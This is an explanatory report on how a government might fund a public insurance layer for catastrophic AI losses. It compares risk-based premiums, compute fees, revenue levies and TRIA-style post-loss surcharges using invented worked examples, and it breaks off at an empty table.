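# Paying for a public AI loss layer: premiums, recoupment surcharges, revenue levies and compute charges

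## What a public layer for AI losses is and how it can be paid for

A public layer for AI losses is a band of losses caused by artificial intelligence that the state commits to pay, above whatever AI developers, their insurers and any industry pool have already paid. The United States has had a public layer for nuclear accidents since 1957 and one for terrorism since 2002. For AI it has only proposals, and most of them devote far more words to what the state should cover than to where the money should come from. A government can charge a premium for the cover, pay losses first and bill an industry afterwards, or put a levy on revenue or on the computing power used to train models. The choice affects who bears the cost and how carefully developers behave, and it can determine whether anyone is left to collect from when the government seeks the money.

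### How losses stack

Insurers cover a very large loss in layers, and each layer starts to pay only when the one beneath it has run out. A firm's or an industry's retention is the part of a loss it must bear before the next layer pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system causes $55 billion of damage and its developer is liable for all of it. The developer pays the first $100 million from its own funds. Its insurer pays the next $400 million, the limit of the policy. A pool to which every developer belongs pays the next $14.5 billion, and the state pays the remaining $40 billion. If the damage were only $10 billion, the pool would pay the last $9.5 billion and the state would pay nothing.

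*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) favours making the pool a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. AI companies would insure one another through it and pay premiums that reflect their risk and level of activity. If they failed to form one, the paper suggests that the government consider making catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less forcing insurers to offer it through a joint underwriting company, a dedicated pool for risks that the ordinary market leaves uncovered. Industry premiums can fund either kind of pool, but the band of losses above it needs public money.

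Nobody has settled where that band should begin. In a description of research on a US federal backstop, Trout refers to disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private markets without exceeding their capacity, and use $50 billion as a rule of thumb for the point beyond which a catastrophe becomes nearly uninsurable by conventional private means. A higher starting point leaves the state with fewer losses to pay for and a smaller part of each.

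### Why private cover stops early

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, can buy very little cover compared with what they might owe. The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks (relayed by Insurance Journal, October 2025). Another source said the true amount was significantly lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of potential multibillion-dollar claims. The $300 million is therefore an upper bound, and it is a year old. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared it with the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors, of which it is 0.5%.

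Other firms face the same shortage. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported coverage limit, from its own funds. Businesses that use AI but don't develop it can buy specialist policies, but these cover at most $25 million to $50 million. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies.

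Missing data explains part of this, and data will accumulate. The harder problem is that thousands of businesses run the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them expects 100 losses a year, or $100 million. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 losses, so the annual total rarely differs from $100 million by more than $20 million or $30 million. If all 10,000 businesses instead run the same model, and either all of them suffer the loss or none does, the expected cost is still $100 million a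 year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. Adding customers usually makes an insurer's losses more predictable, but here it only increases the amount owed in the bad year.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, test this case against six standard conditions for insurability. It fails independence of losses outright, and it also fails affordability, because a premium that priced in the largest correlated loss would be more than any buyer would plausibly pay. The premium would be so high because an insurer must keep $10 billion available for the bad year, and the owners of that money want a return in all the other years. With a catastrophe bond, for instance, investors put up the whole sum in advance and lose some or all of it if the disaster happens. If they asked for 5 percent a year on top of the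 expected loss, the cover would cost $600 million a year to insure against losses that average $100 million.

A state can avoid most of that cost because it can borrow after the event. The Hamilton Project's *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (2026) relies on this advantage, though it concerns extreme weather, not AI. It proposes a body called "US Re" that would sell reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Because the federal government can borrow heavily at attractive rates, US Re could pay claims reliably without the high and volatile costs of private reinsurers. The same advantage could let a state charge for a public AI layer at close to its expected cost. It also makes charging nothing easy, since the state needs no cash until a disaster happens.

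Two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted and a dedicated AI insurance market to grow as it did for cyber risk, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry builds shared data, standards and catastrophe models. Even those limits would not fully cover a loss of $40 billion or more. Leung and colleagues nonetheless expect a government backstop to be the last of six possible structures to form, after provider indemnities, pools and catastrophe bonds, because it is politically difficult and no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

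### What the layered proposals leave open

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages. Its preferred template is the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law under which operators carry private insurance, the industry pays for a second layer after an accident, and the government backs both. CSIS insists that federal money should cover only losses beyond what industry capital covers, and never replace that capital. It also wants the statute to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. In its recommendation, CSIS does not specify who would pay for the federal layer.

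CSIS also argues that if the private market can cover losses by itself, the backstop would never trigger and "thus would cost nothing". That is true of the state's cash payments, but developers would still have paid any premiums charged for the backstop. CSIS therefore seems to assume a layer that somebody pays for after a loss or that taxpayers fund. Even then, the backstop has an expected cost in every year it is in force, including years when it pays nothing out.

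CSIS also describes its backstop in places as modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that under TRIA the Treasury shares insurers' losses and must in some cases recover its spending through surcharges on later premiums. The two models imply different payers, because a nuclear-style layer for AI would sit above a handful of developers, while a terrorism-style layer would sit above the insurers of every business that uses AI. US law gives little guidance on which group will carry the losses initially. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts are unsure whether the company that builds a model or the one that deploys it is liable for the harm. Developers have mostly settled the matter in their own favour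 through contracts. For example, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees of the previous twelve months, except for intellectual-property claims.

CSIS cites the AIUC-led study for a sketch of the layer sizes, with roughly $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but these figures mean something different in the study. There, about $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and the second, which the nuclear industry funds collectively, is about $13 billion. "Low tens of billions" describes the losses that private markets could absorb under strain. The study also has a diagram of a coverage tower for AI, but a note says its proportions are illustrative. The numbers are best read as orders of magnitude borrowed from nuclear power.

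Trout and colleagues say little about funding. They suggest that the government might ask for security requirements, transparency mandates or "premium contributions" in return for its promise, and that the contributions could pay for programmes to manage disruptions caused by AI. They do not say whether the same money would also pay claims, and they leave a full treatment of catastrophe cover to a later paper. They do see the danger of leaving funding vague, since they call the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

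Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, a risk pool administered by the industry, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest events. The pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, a smaller role than the pool has in the nuclear scheme. That could leave a wide gap between the pool's upper limit and the point where the federal tier begins, or the federal tier could begin lower and be more expensive. Stetler describes the third tier as "federally backed" in the abstract of the paper's first version and as a backstop in the abstract of the published version, but doesn't specify in either who would fund it. The word "reinsurance" doesn't settle this, because US Re would sell its cover in advance, while the terrorism programme, also a form of federal reinsurance, recovers money later.

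*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes an indemnity programme that would charge developers before any loss. Trout and colleagues point out that the state is already the insurer of last resort in practice and cannot credibly promise to stand aside in a disaster. If a statute doesn't specify funding, general taxpayers therefore pay, through borrowing and later taxes.

### Timing and base

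Every charge that could fund the public layer has a timing and a base, which can be combined freely. "Charge" here means any compulsory payment for that purpose, whatever the law calls it. A charge is pre-loss if the state collects it before a loss occurs, and post-loss if the state pays out first and recovers the money afterwards, which is called recoupment. The base is the quantity used to calculate what each payer owes. It might be insurance premiums, revenue, estimated risk, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP) used to train a model.

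| Base | Collected before a loss | Collected after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premiums | A yearly percentage on every policy that covers AI | A surcharge on policies until the state has its money back |
| Revenue | A yearly levy on developers' sales | A bill to each developer in proportion to its sales |
| Training compute | A charge per FLOP when a developer trains a model | A bill in proportion to the compute each developer used in the years before the loss |
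| Estimated risk | A risk-based premium equal to the expected loss that the payer creates | A bill in proportion to each developer's risk rating before the loss |

People who argue about funding often confuse the choice of when to collect the money with the choice of base. The objection that a surcharge after a disaster makes careful firms pay for a careless one is mainly about the base. It applies equally to a flat levy collected in advance, and a post-loss bill based on risk ratings would largely meet it. The objection that the guilty firm may be bankrupt by the time the bill arrives is about timing, and changing the base would not help. A legislature can also collect both before and after a loss, for instance by charging a modest premium every year and assessing the industry if a loss exceeds what the premiums have raised.

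Premiums, fees and taxes differ in what the payer gets in return. A developer that pays a premium has cover, and loses it if it stops paying. A fee pays for a service or for the cost of dealing with the payer, such as the salaries of officials who assess developers' safety practices. A tax gives the payer nothing specific in return. The developer owes it whether or not it wants cover, and the state may spend the proceeds on the public layer or on roads. How a charge works determines which of these it is, whatever the statute calls it. If the state would pay for a developer's disaster whether or not that developer had contributed, the "premium" works as a tax, and developers have a strong incentive to avoid it if they can.

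The company that pays a charge does not necessarily bear its cost. The incidence of a charge is who is left poorer once prices, wages and profits have adjusted. If developers owe $200 million and raise their prices enough to recover $150 million of it, their customers bear three quarters of the cost, a share called the pass-through. The other $50 million comes out of profits or wages. Customers that are businesses may raise their own prices in turn, passing some of the cost on to their own customers.

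A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Suppose a firm could raise at most $2 billion and has a 0.05 percent chance per year of causing $40 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the firm's own expected payment is only $1 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Its owners would therefore see a $5 million safety measure that removes the danger as a waste of money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gives this as one reason to require developers to carry insurance, because they are judgment-proof to some extent and liability alone will not make them careful enough. A public layer compensates victims, but the firm will still leave the other $19 million out of its calculation unless the charge that funds the layer makes the firm pay it.

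### An example industry

The charges can be compared on equal terms by applying them all to an invented industry with four developers. Every number in the table is made up.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Share of training compute | Yearly chance of a loss that costs the public layer $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 50% | 0.10% |
| B | $30 billion | 30% | 0.20% |
| C | $9 billion | 15% | 0.15% |
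| D | $1 billion | 5% | 0.05% |
| Total | $100 billion | 100% | 0.50% |

The shares deliberately differ from column to column. A is the largest developer by revenue and by compute, but B is twice as likely as A to cause the disaster. C earns 9 percent of the revenue and creates 30 percent of the risk. A charge that looks fair by one column will therefore look unfair by another, and the shares in a real industry may differ just as much.

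The four chances add up to 0.5 percent a year, so the state pays once in 200 years on average. With a payout of $40 billion, the public layer costs an average of $200 million a year. This figure is correct even if two developers could cause a loss in the same year, because expected losses can be added together.

Real estimates of such chances are much less certain than a table suggests. Trout recalls that in the early decades of nuclear power, insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A fifty-fold underestimate would turn $200 million into $4 million, and a charge based on the lower figure would in effect be a subsidy.

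Even if the state charges the right amount, the fund will grow slowly. At $200 million a year, the state would have collected $2 billion before interest after ten years without a loss. A single payout would be $40 billion, so the state would have to borrow the other $38 billion.

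## Premiums collected before any loss

A pre-loss premium is the average yearly loss that a payer creates for the public layer, plus a loading for costs and uncertainty. The Hamilton Project's plan for US Re splits the price of private catastrophe reinsurance into the expected loss, the cost of capital and an uncertainty load. The cost of capital pays investors for keeping money ready, and the uncertainty load protects the reinsurer in case it has misjudged the risk. US Re would charge the expected loss in full, but the Treasury's borrowing power would allow it to charge little for capital and perhaps nothing for uncertainty.

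In the example industry, each developer's expected loss is its yearly chance of causing the disaster multiplied by $40 billion.

| Developer | Yearly chance of the loss | Premium before loading | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | $40 million | 0.07% |
| B | 0.20% | $80 million | 0.27% |
| C | 0.15% | $60 million | 0.67% |
| D | 0.05% | $20 million | 2.00% |
| Total | 0.50% | $200 million | 0.20% |

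B has half of A's revenue but pays twice the premium. D is the safest of the four and pays the least, but its premium as a share of revenue is thirty times A's.

Governments often avoid premium differences like these. The Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022) gives two reasons: they want cover to be affordable, and they may lack the data to set more than an average rate or rates for a few broad classes of risk. If each of the four developers paid the average of $50 million, D would overpay by $30 million and A by $10 million, and B and C would underpay by the same amounts.

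### How much is really paid in advance

At $200 million a year, and ignoring interest, the fund would take 200 years to reach $40 billion. A loss would probably occur before then. If the chance of a loss is 0.5 percent each year, the chance of 200 years without one is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 percent. Interest of 3 percent would cut the wait to about 66 years, which is still longer than anyone can plan for in this industry.

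The state could collect faster, but to hold half of the $40 billion within ten years, it would need $2 billion a year, which is ten times the expected loss and 2 percent of the industry's revenue. If the developers kept their risk-based shares, every premium in the table would rise tenfold. A could pay $400 million, but D would owe $200 million, a fifth of its revenue. Only a tenth of the charge would cover the expected loss, and the rest would be compulsory saving for a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening in those ten years.

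Even this fund would be $20 billion short if the loss came at the end of the decade, so it would need a credit line from the Treasury. The fund that charged only expected loss would have to borrow $38 billion, and interest at 4 percent would come to $1.52 billion a year, more than seven times its premium income. Either premiums would rise steeply or the debt would grow until taxpayers absorbed it. Most of the money would then arrive after the disaster, even though the scheme is described as prefunded.

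Florida's hurricane fund relies on both premiums and borrowing. It sells compulsory reinsurance to home insurers and owes them at most $17 billion in a contract year. According to the Hamilton Project, in 2024 it held $7 billion in premiums and $3.25 billion that it had borrowed in advance. To pay the full $17 billion, it would have had to borrow the other $6.75 billion after a storm. It can repay its bonds by charging property and casualty policies across the state. More than thirty years after the fund began, premiums had prefunded about 41 percent of the most it could owe.

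The federal flood insurance programme's premiums have been too low to repay its loans from the Treasury. It owed $17.7 billion at the end of 2007, after Hurricane Katrina. Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017, but by March 2025 the programme owed $22.5 billion.

Instead of extending a credit line, the Treasury could back a fund by selling it "contingent claims". US Re would pay smaller losses from reserves and buy these claims for larger ones, perhaps with loans for the most extreme. Under a contingent claim, the Treasury pays when a loss passes a set size, and nobody repays it. In return, it collects a yearly price equal to its own expected loss plus the cost of supplying cash at short notice. In the example industry, the Treasury would keep the $200 million every year and pay the whole $40 billion when the disaster comes. The developers would owe nothing further, whereas with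 a loan they would owe nearly all of it. Premiums can be identical under the two arrangements, so a bill that specifies the premium but not the Treasury's contract doesn't settle whether the developers or the Treasury would bear most of the loss.

Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, has paid the Treasury £1.4 billion in premiums for an unlimited guarantee. Any money it draws under the guarantee is still a loan, which it must repay over the following years.

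### How bank funds set their targets

Bank regulators have long experience deciding how large a standing fund should be. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees bank deposits and charges banks for the guarantee every quarter. Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* puts the FDIC's fund at $153.9 billion at the end of 2025. In that quarter the fund took in $3.0 billion from banks and $1.2 billion in interest, and spent $0.6 billion on running costs.

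The law requires the fund to hold at least 1.35 percent of insured deposits, and the FDIC's board must also designate a target ratio each year. *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (Felton, 2025) recommended keeping the target at 2 percent, where it has stood since the board first set it for 2011, according to Reg Report's *FDIC continues 2% target ratio for deposit insurance fund* (2024). The fund has never had a deadline for reaching the target, but it does have one for returning to the legal minimum. After the ratio fell below 1.35 percent in 2020, the FDIC adopted a plan to restore it by September 2028. The ratio was 1.15 percent at the end of 2023 and recovered sooner than the plan required. Compliance Alliance, relaying an FDIC bulletin, gives a more recent figure of 1.48 percent.

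Each bank's rate depends on its risk. Established community banks currently pay between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), under a formula that combines financial data with supervisors' examination ratings, according to the Kansas City Fed. In June 2026, with the fund above its floor, the board proposed cutting rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones (Orrick, 2026). Large banks could get a further cut of half a basis point by passing a test of the virtual data room that a buyer would need if the bank failed. The proposal would also raise the threshold for a large bank from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, which would move 76 banks into the small category (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules*, 2026).

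Even here, people disagree about what to measure the fund against. The law also allows a comparable percentage of the assessment base, the wider quantity on which banks pay premiums. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), insured deposits measure what the fund has explicitly promised to protect, while the assessment base matches how it collects premiums.

The EU's Single Resolution Fund, which helps to wind up or restructure failing banks, collected contributions toward a set target by a set date and then stopped charging. The target is at least 1 percent of covered deposits in the 21 countries of the banking union. Contributions are calculated from that total, and larger and riskier banks owe more. Banks built the fund up over eight years and paid €11.3 billion in the last of them, which brought it to about €77.6 billion, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of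 ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The board checks the level every year. At the end of 2025 the fund held over €81 billion, and the Single Resolution Board's *Third year SRB will not impose Single Resolution Fund levies* announced another year without contributions. A bank that joins during such a pause gets protection that other banks paid for, and an AI fund would have the same problem with later entrants.

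An AI fund could copy the FDIC's floors, targets and yearly checks, but the ratios would be of little use. The FDIC's fund holds $153.9 billion against roughly $10.8 trillion of insured deposits. That ratio of 1.42 percent is tolerable because banks mostly fail a few at a time and a failed bank leaves assets to sell. The public layer in the example pays either nothing or $40 billion. A fund holding 1.42 percent of $40 billion would have $568 million, less than three years' premiums, and the Treasury would supply more than 98 percent of the payout.

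### What the budget would show

The FDIC earns its interest on US Treasury securities, and a federal AI fund would presumably hold them too. Developers would pay premiums to the Treasury, which would give the fund securities and spend the cash on general government expenses. After a disaster, the fund would redeem the securities, and the Treasury would have to raise $40 billion by borrowing from the public, increasing taxes or cutting other spending. The fund's securities are therefore a claim by one part of the government on another. They ease the burden of the disaster only if the premiums led the government to borrow less in the years before it.

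Interest works the same way. The Congressional Budget Office notes that interest the flood programme pays to the Treasury has no net effect on the deficit, because both are parts of the government. Interest the Treasury paid to an AI fund would also cancel out. Taxpayers would pay the 3 percent interest that shortened the wait from 200 years to 66, as a return on money the developers had in effect lent them.

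The federal budget counts insurance programmes on a cash basis, recording premiums and claims in the years when the money moves. The Congressional Budget Office's projections usually cover ten years, and for rare events such as terrorist attacks it constructs many scenarios and weights each by its probability. Under that method, premiums of $200 million a year would bring in $2 billion over the decade against expected claims of $2 billion, so the programme would appear to have no net effect on the deficit. The faster charge of $2 billion a year would bring in $20 billion against the same expected claims and appear to reduce the deficit by $18 billion. A legislature short of money might well use that reduction to justify spending elsewhere. If it did, the fund would be full of securities when the disaster came, but the government would be deeper in debt than it would otherwise have been.

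Actual results would also mislead, because in 199 years out of 200, on average, the accounts would show income and no claims, whatever the true risk. Deposit insurance had a similar problem in the 1980s. Hundreds of savings institutions became insolvent while the cash budget gave little warning of the cost, which rose because the government acted late.

Accrual accounting would record the expected cost when the state takes on the risk. US law already treats federal loans and loan guarantees this way but exempts deposit, crop, flood and pension insurance, as PolicyRisk's *Title 2, §661e* shows. The Congressional Budget Office's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* warns that accrual estimates are complex, volatile and sensitive to technical assumptions. For AI, the estimate would depend almost entirely on one assumption, the yearly chance of a disaster, and an honest revision of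 that number could change the recorded cost more than decades of premiums would. Accrual still seems the better choice, because it lets legislators see and debate the number.

A further adjustment, called fair value, adds what investors would demand for bearing the risk. The Congressional Budget Office considers it less useful for crop and flood insurance, where losses depend little on the state of the economy. An AI disaster large enough to reach the public layer might well coincide with a financial crash, and taxpayers would then owe the $40 billion when they could least afford it. In that case $200 million understates the cost of the promise, even if all four probabilities are right.

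### A fee for each training run

The indemnity programme that Trout proposed in 2024 is meant to set premiums without any history of losses. Developers would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the run's effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Because a model may stay in use for years after training, this single fee would have to cover the risk over the model's whole working life.

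The programme estimates the risk by surveying experts, including the developers it covers. Developers know things about their own models that outsiders don't, and Trout wants the fee to reflect that knowledge. A developer could also see from the survey which dangers raise its fee, and so which ones it should fix.

Trout would spend part of the proceeds on safety research, using a matching rule called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the fees supply $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million and no match. The rule favours research that many developers want but none would fund alone. However, a single developer could obtain the same $12 million match by contributing $1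 million itself and secretly giving three others $1 million each to contribute.

Each dollar spent on research leaves a dollar less in the fund. If the programme spent the whole $200 million a year on research, the Treasury would have to borrow all $40 billion after a disaster, just as it would if the programme had charged nothing. Trout's fee is best understood as a price on risk, which may make a disaster less likely but saves little or nothing to pay for one.

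### The Bayesian Truth Serum

A survey about catastrophes has an obvious weakness: nobody can check the answers. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for this kind of question. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will pick each one. A respondent who picks answer k and predicts the shares p scores

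ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where x is the share of the panel that actually picked an answer, y is the share that the panel predicted on average (a geometric mean), and the sum runs over all the answers. The left-hand term pays people whose answer proves more common than the panel expected. The right-hand term is zero for a perfect prediction and becomes more negative as the prediction gets worse.

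Suppose that 100 people answer whether developer B's yearly chance of causing the loss is above 0.1 percent. Everyone predicts that 20 percent will say yes, and 30 percent do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 for predicting 20 percent. A prediction of 5 percent would have lost 0.32.

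Honest answers score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately thinks the answer is yes will guess that yes is fairly common and that those who think no are underestimating how common it is. That person therefore expects yes to be more common than the panel predicts, and someone who thinks no expects the same of no. Prelec proved that honesty is a respondent's best strategy if everyone else is honest, provided that the panel is large, its members start from shared background beliefs, and they care only about their scores.

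Developers also care about their fees. If the programme averages 100 estimates and B reports 0.1 percent when it believes 0.2 percent, the average drops by 0.001 percentage points and B saves $400,000 a year. To keep B honest, the score would have to put more than that at stake. In the version above, the scores add up to zero, so the losers pay the winners. Few academics would join a panel where an unpopular opinion might cost them several hundred thousand dollars. The programme could pay everyone a large fixed sum to take part, but this would use part of the $200 million.

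Collusion is the more serious problem. Suppose that 15 of the 30 people who believe yes work for developers and quietly agree to answer no. The panel still predicts 20 percent for yes, but only 15 percent now give that answer. Each "no" earns 0.06, and the 15 people who honestly answered yes lose 0.29 each. A conspirator who answered honestly would lose money too, so each has a financial reason to keep to the agreement. The four developers in the example would all gain from a low estimate, and so would their employees, many of whom own shares. Employees would also hesitate to write that their company's model might cause a $40 billion disaster, since the document could turn up in a lawsuit.

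The programme could ignore B's answers when it sets B's fee. This would remove the direct temptation, but the programme would also lose B's knowledge of its own models, which was the reason for asking developers. A panel of independent experts with access to the models looks safer, although the programme would still lose some inside information. Whoever is on the panel, the Truth Serum rewards sincere opinions without checking them against events, so if the experts all share the same mistake, it will reward them for reporting it.

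### Can anyone price a loss that has never happened?

Carpenter and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over whether insurers can price frontier AI risk. Some sceptics point out that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades, and doubt that insurers will ever be able to price risks as varied and unforeseen as those from frontier AI. Others think that financial products already used for climate risk could do it.

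Loss experience will give little guidance on whether the premium is right. In the example industry, the chance of ten years without a loss is 95 percent. If the true risk were only a tenth as large, the chance would be 99.5 percent. A decade without a loss would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one premium to the other, though the fair charge would be $200 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. Even for hurricanes, which are far more frequent, past losses can be a poor guide. Insured hurricane losses in Florida were over $17 billion in 2005, zero from 2006 to 2016 and $24 billion in 2017, according to the Hamilton Project, and the commercial models that insurers use can still produce substantially different results.

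If the state surveys experts, it also has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put a developer's yearly chance of a loss at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, which gives a premium of $40 million, while the mean is 2.2 percent, which gives $889 million. If the state gives each expert equal weight, the expected loss follows from the mean, and the highest estimate accounts for most of the premium. The median protects developers from a single alarmist, but it ignores the possibility that the alarmist is right. The choice between mean and median affects the premium more here than any refinement in how the panel reports its beliefs.

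Investors could supply a price instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers have a stronger reason than survey respondents to estimate the odds carefully. But the Hamilton Project judged this method a poor benchmark for US Re, because bond rates include the investors' cost of capital, which a state doesn't face. A bond price is still a useful check. If investors would cover a developer for 1 percent a year and the official premium implies a 3 percent chance of loss, the panel would need to explain the difference.

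Relative risk may be easier to judge than absolute risk. Experts who have no idea whether B's chance is 0.2 or 0.02 percent might still agree that B is about twice as dangerous as A. The legislature could then set the total charge on other grounds and divide it among developers by relative risk. A proposal in Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, would follow the FDIC's model and approximate each developer's riskiness with a formula based on inputs such as compute, parameter count and AI revenue. Officials could verify these inputs, and developers could not lower their fees by tailoring their answers to a questionnaire. But the formula would have less evidence behind it than bank formulas, which draw on a long record of failures and on supervisors' ratings. Nobody has yet shown that a developer's parameter count predicts catastrophes.

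### The nuclear fee

The United States has charged premiums for a public layer under similar uncertainty. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that money would be available for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). It set the fee for the government's indemnity so that anyone could calculate it from a reactor's licence.

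The schedule is still in force in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees*, which dates from 1960. For $400 million to $500 million of indemnity, the fee for a reactor is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. The rate falls in steps to $6 for indemnity below $100 million. The fee for a plant that processes plutonium is a flat $5,000. A reactor's fee does not depend on its design, safety record or distance from the nearest city.

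A large reactor with 3 million kilowatts of thermal capacity would owe $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.018 percent. That would be a fair price if the reactor used up the whole indemnity about once in 5,600 years. Trout recalls early estimates of a serious incident once in 400 reactor-years or once in 20,000. If every such incident cost the full $500 million, the fair annual fee would be $1.25 million under the first estimate and $25,000 under the second. The actual fee lies between the two, but it didn't depend on which estimate was right. Most incidents would have cost less than $500 million, so the insurers' estimate of once in 400 doesn't prove that the fee was too low.

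The government's indemnity equals the legal limit on liability minus the cover that the operator must arrange privately. For large power reactors, private insurance and the industry's own pool now reach that limit, so the government has nothing left to indemnify and the fee for these reactors drops to the minimum of $100 a year.

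## Surcharges on insurance policies after a loss

Under TRIA, the US Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance and relies on surcharges after an attack to recover some or all of what it pays out. No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack since Congress passed the law in 2002, so the Treasury has never paid a claim or collected a surcharge. The only evidence of how recoupment would work comes from the statute and simulations.

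Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed roughly two thirds of it, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began excluding terrorism. TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance. These eligible lines include fire, general liability and workers' compensation, but not professional liability. Insurers may set their own price for the cover, subject to state regulation, and customers may generally decline it.

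### How insurers and the Treasury share a loss

The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous, and its perpetrators must have meant to coerce the US population or government. The Secretary cannot certify an attack that causes less than $5 million of insured losses. The 2013 Boston bombing fell below that threshold, according to Webel's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022), a Congressional Research Service overview.

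The Treasury pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a calendar year. Even then, each insurer first bears a deductible of 20 percent of the premiums it earned in eligible lines the year before. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible. An insurer that earned $10 billion in those premiums has a deductible of $2 billion. If its losses are $7 billion, the Treasury pays $4 billion of the remaining $5 billion, and the insurer bears $3 billion in all.

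The sharing stops when insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for losses above that amount, so policyholders bear them.

Congress has raised the industry's retention several times. In 2003 the deductible was 7 percent of premiums, and the Treasury paid 90 percent of losses above that. The deductible also rises without new legislation as the insurance market grows. Insurers earned $327.0 billion in premiums in eligible lines in 2025, so their deductibles now total about $65 billion.

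### How much the Treasury must recover

The law sets an aggregate retention amount, which is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. If insurers bear less than this in a large attack, their policyholders must make up the difference, plus 40 percent. The Treasury must collect

1.4 × (R − I),

where R is the aggregate retention amount or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller, and I is what insurers have borne through their deductibles and their 20 percent share. If I is larger than R, the Treasury need not collect anything.

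Webel works through several cases using the 2022 retention amount of $42.7 billion. The calculation assumes that deductibles absorb 30 percent of the loss, although the true share would depend on which insurers the attack affected. After a $50 billion attack, insurers pay $15 billion in deductibles and 20 percent of the other $35 billion, or $7 billion. They bear $22 billion in all, and the Treasury pays $28 billion. The Treasury must then collect 1.4 times the $20.7 billion gap between $42.7 billion and $22 billion, or $29 billion. This is close to the $28 billion it paid only by coincidence, because the gap covers just $20.7 billion of that amount and the extra 40 percent adds about $8.3 billion.

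If an attack causes $100 billion in losses, insurers pay $30 billion in deductibles and $14 billion of the remaining $70 billion. Their total of $44 billion exceeds the retention amount, so the Treasury does not have to recover any of the $56 billion it has paid.

The last column of the table shows the same cases with the 2026 retention amount of $58.7 billion, which changes the results considerably.

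| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Treasury must collect, 2022 | Treasury must collect, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
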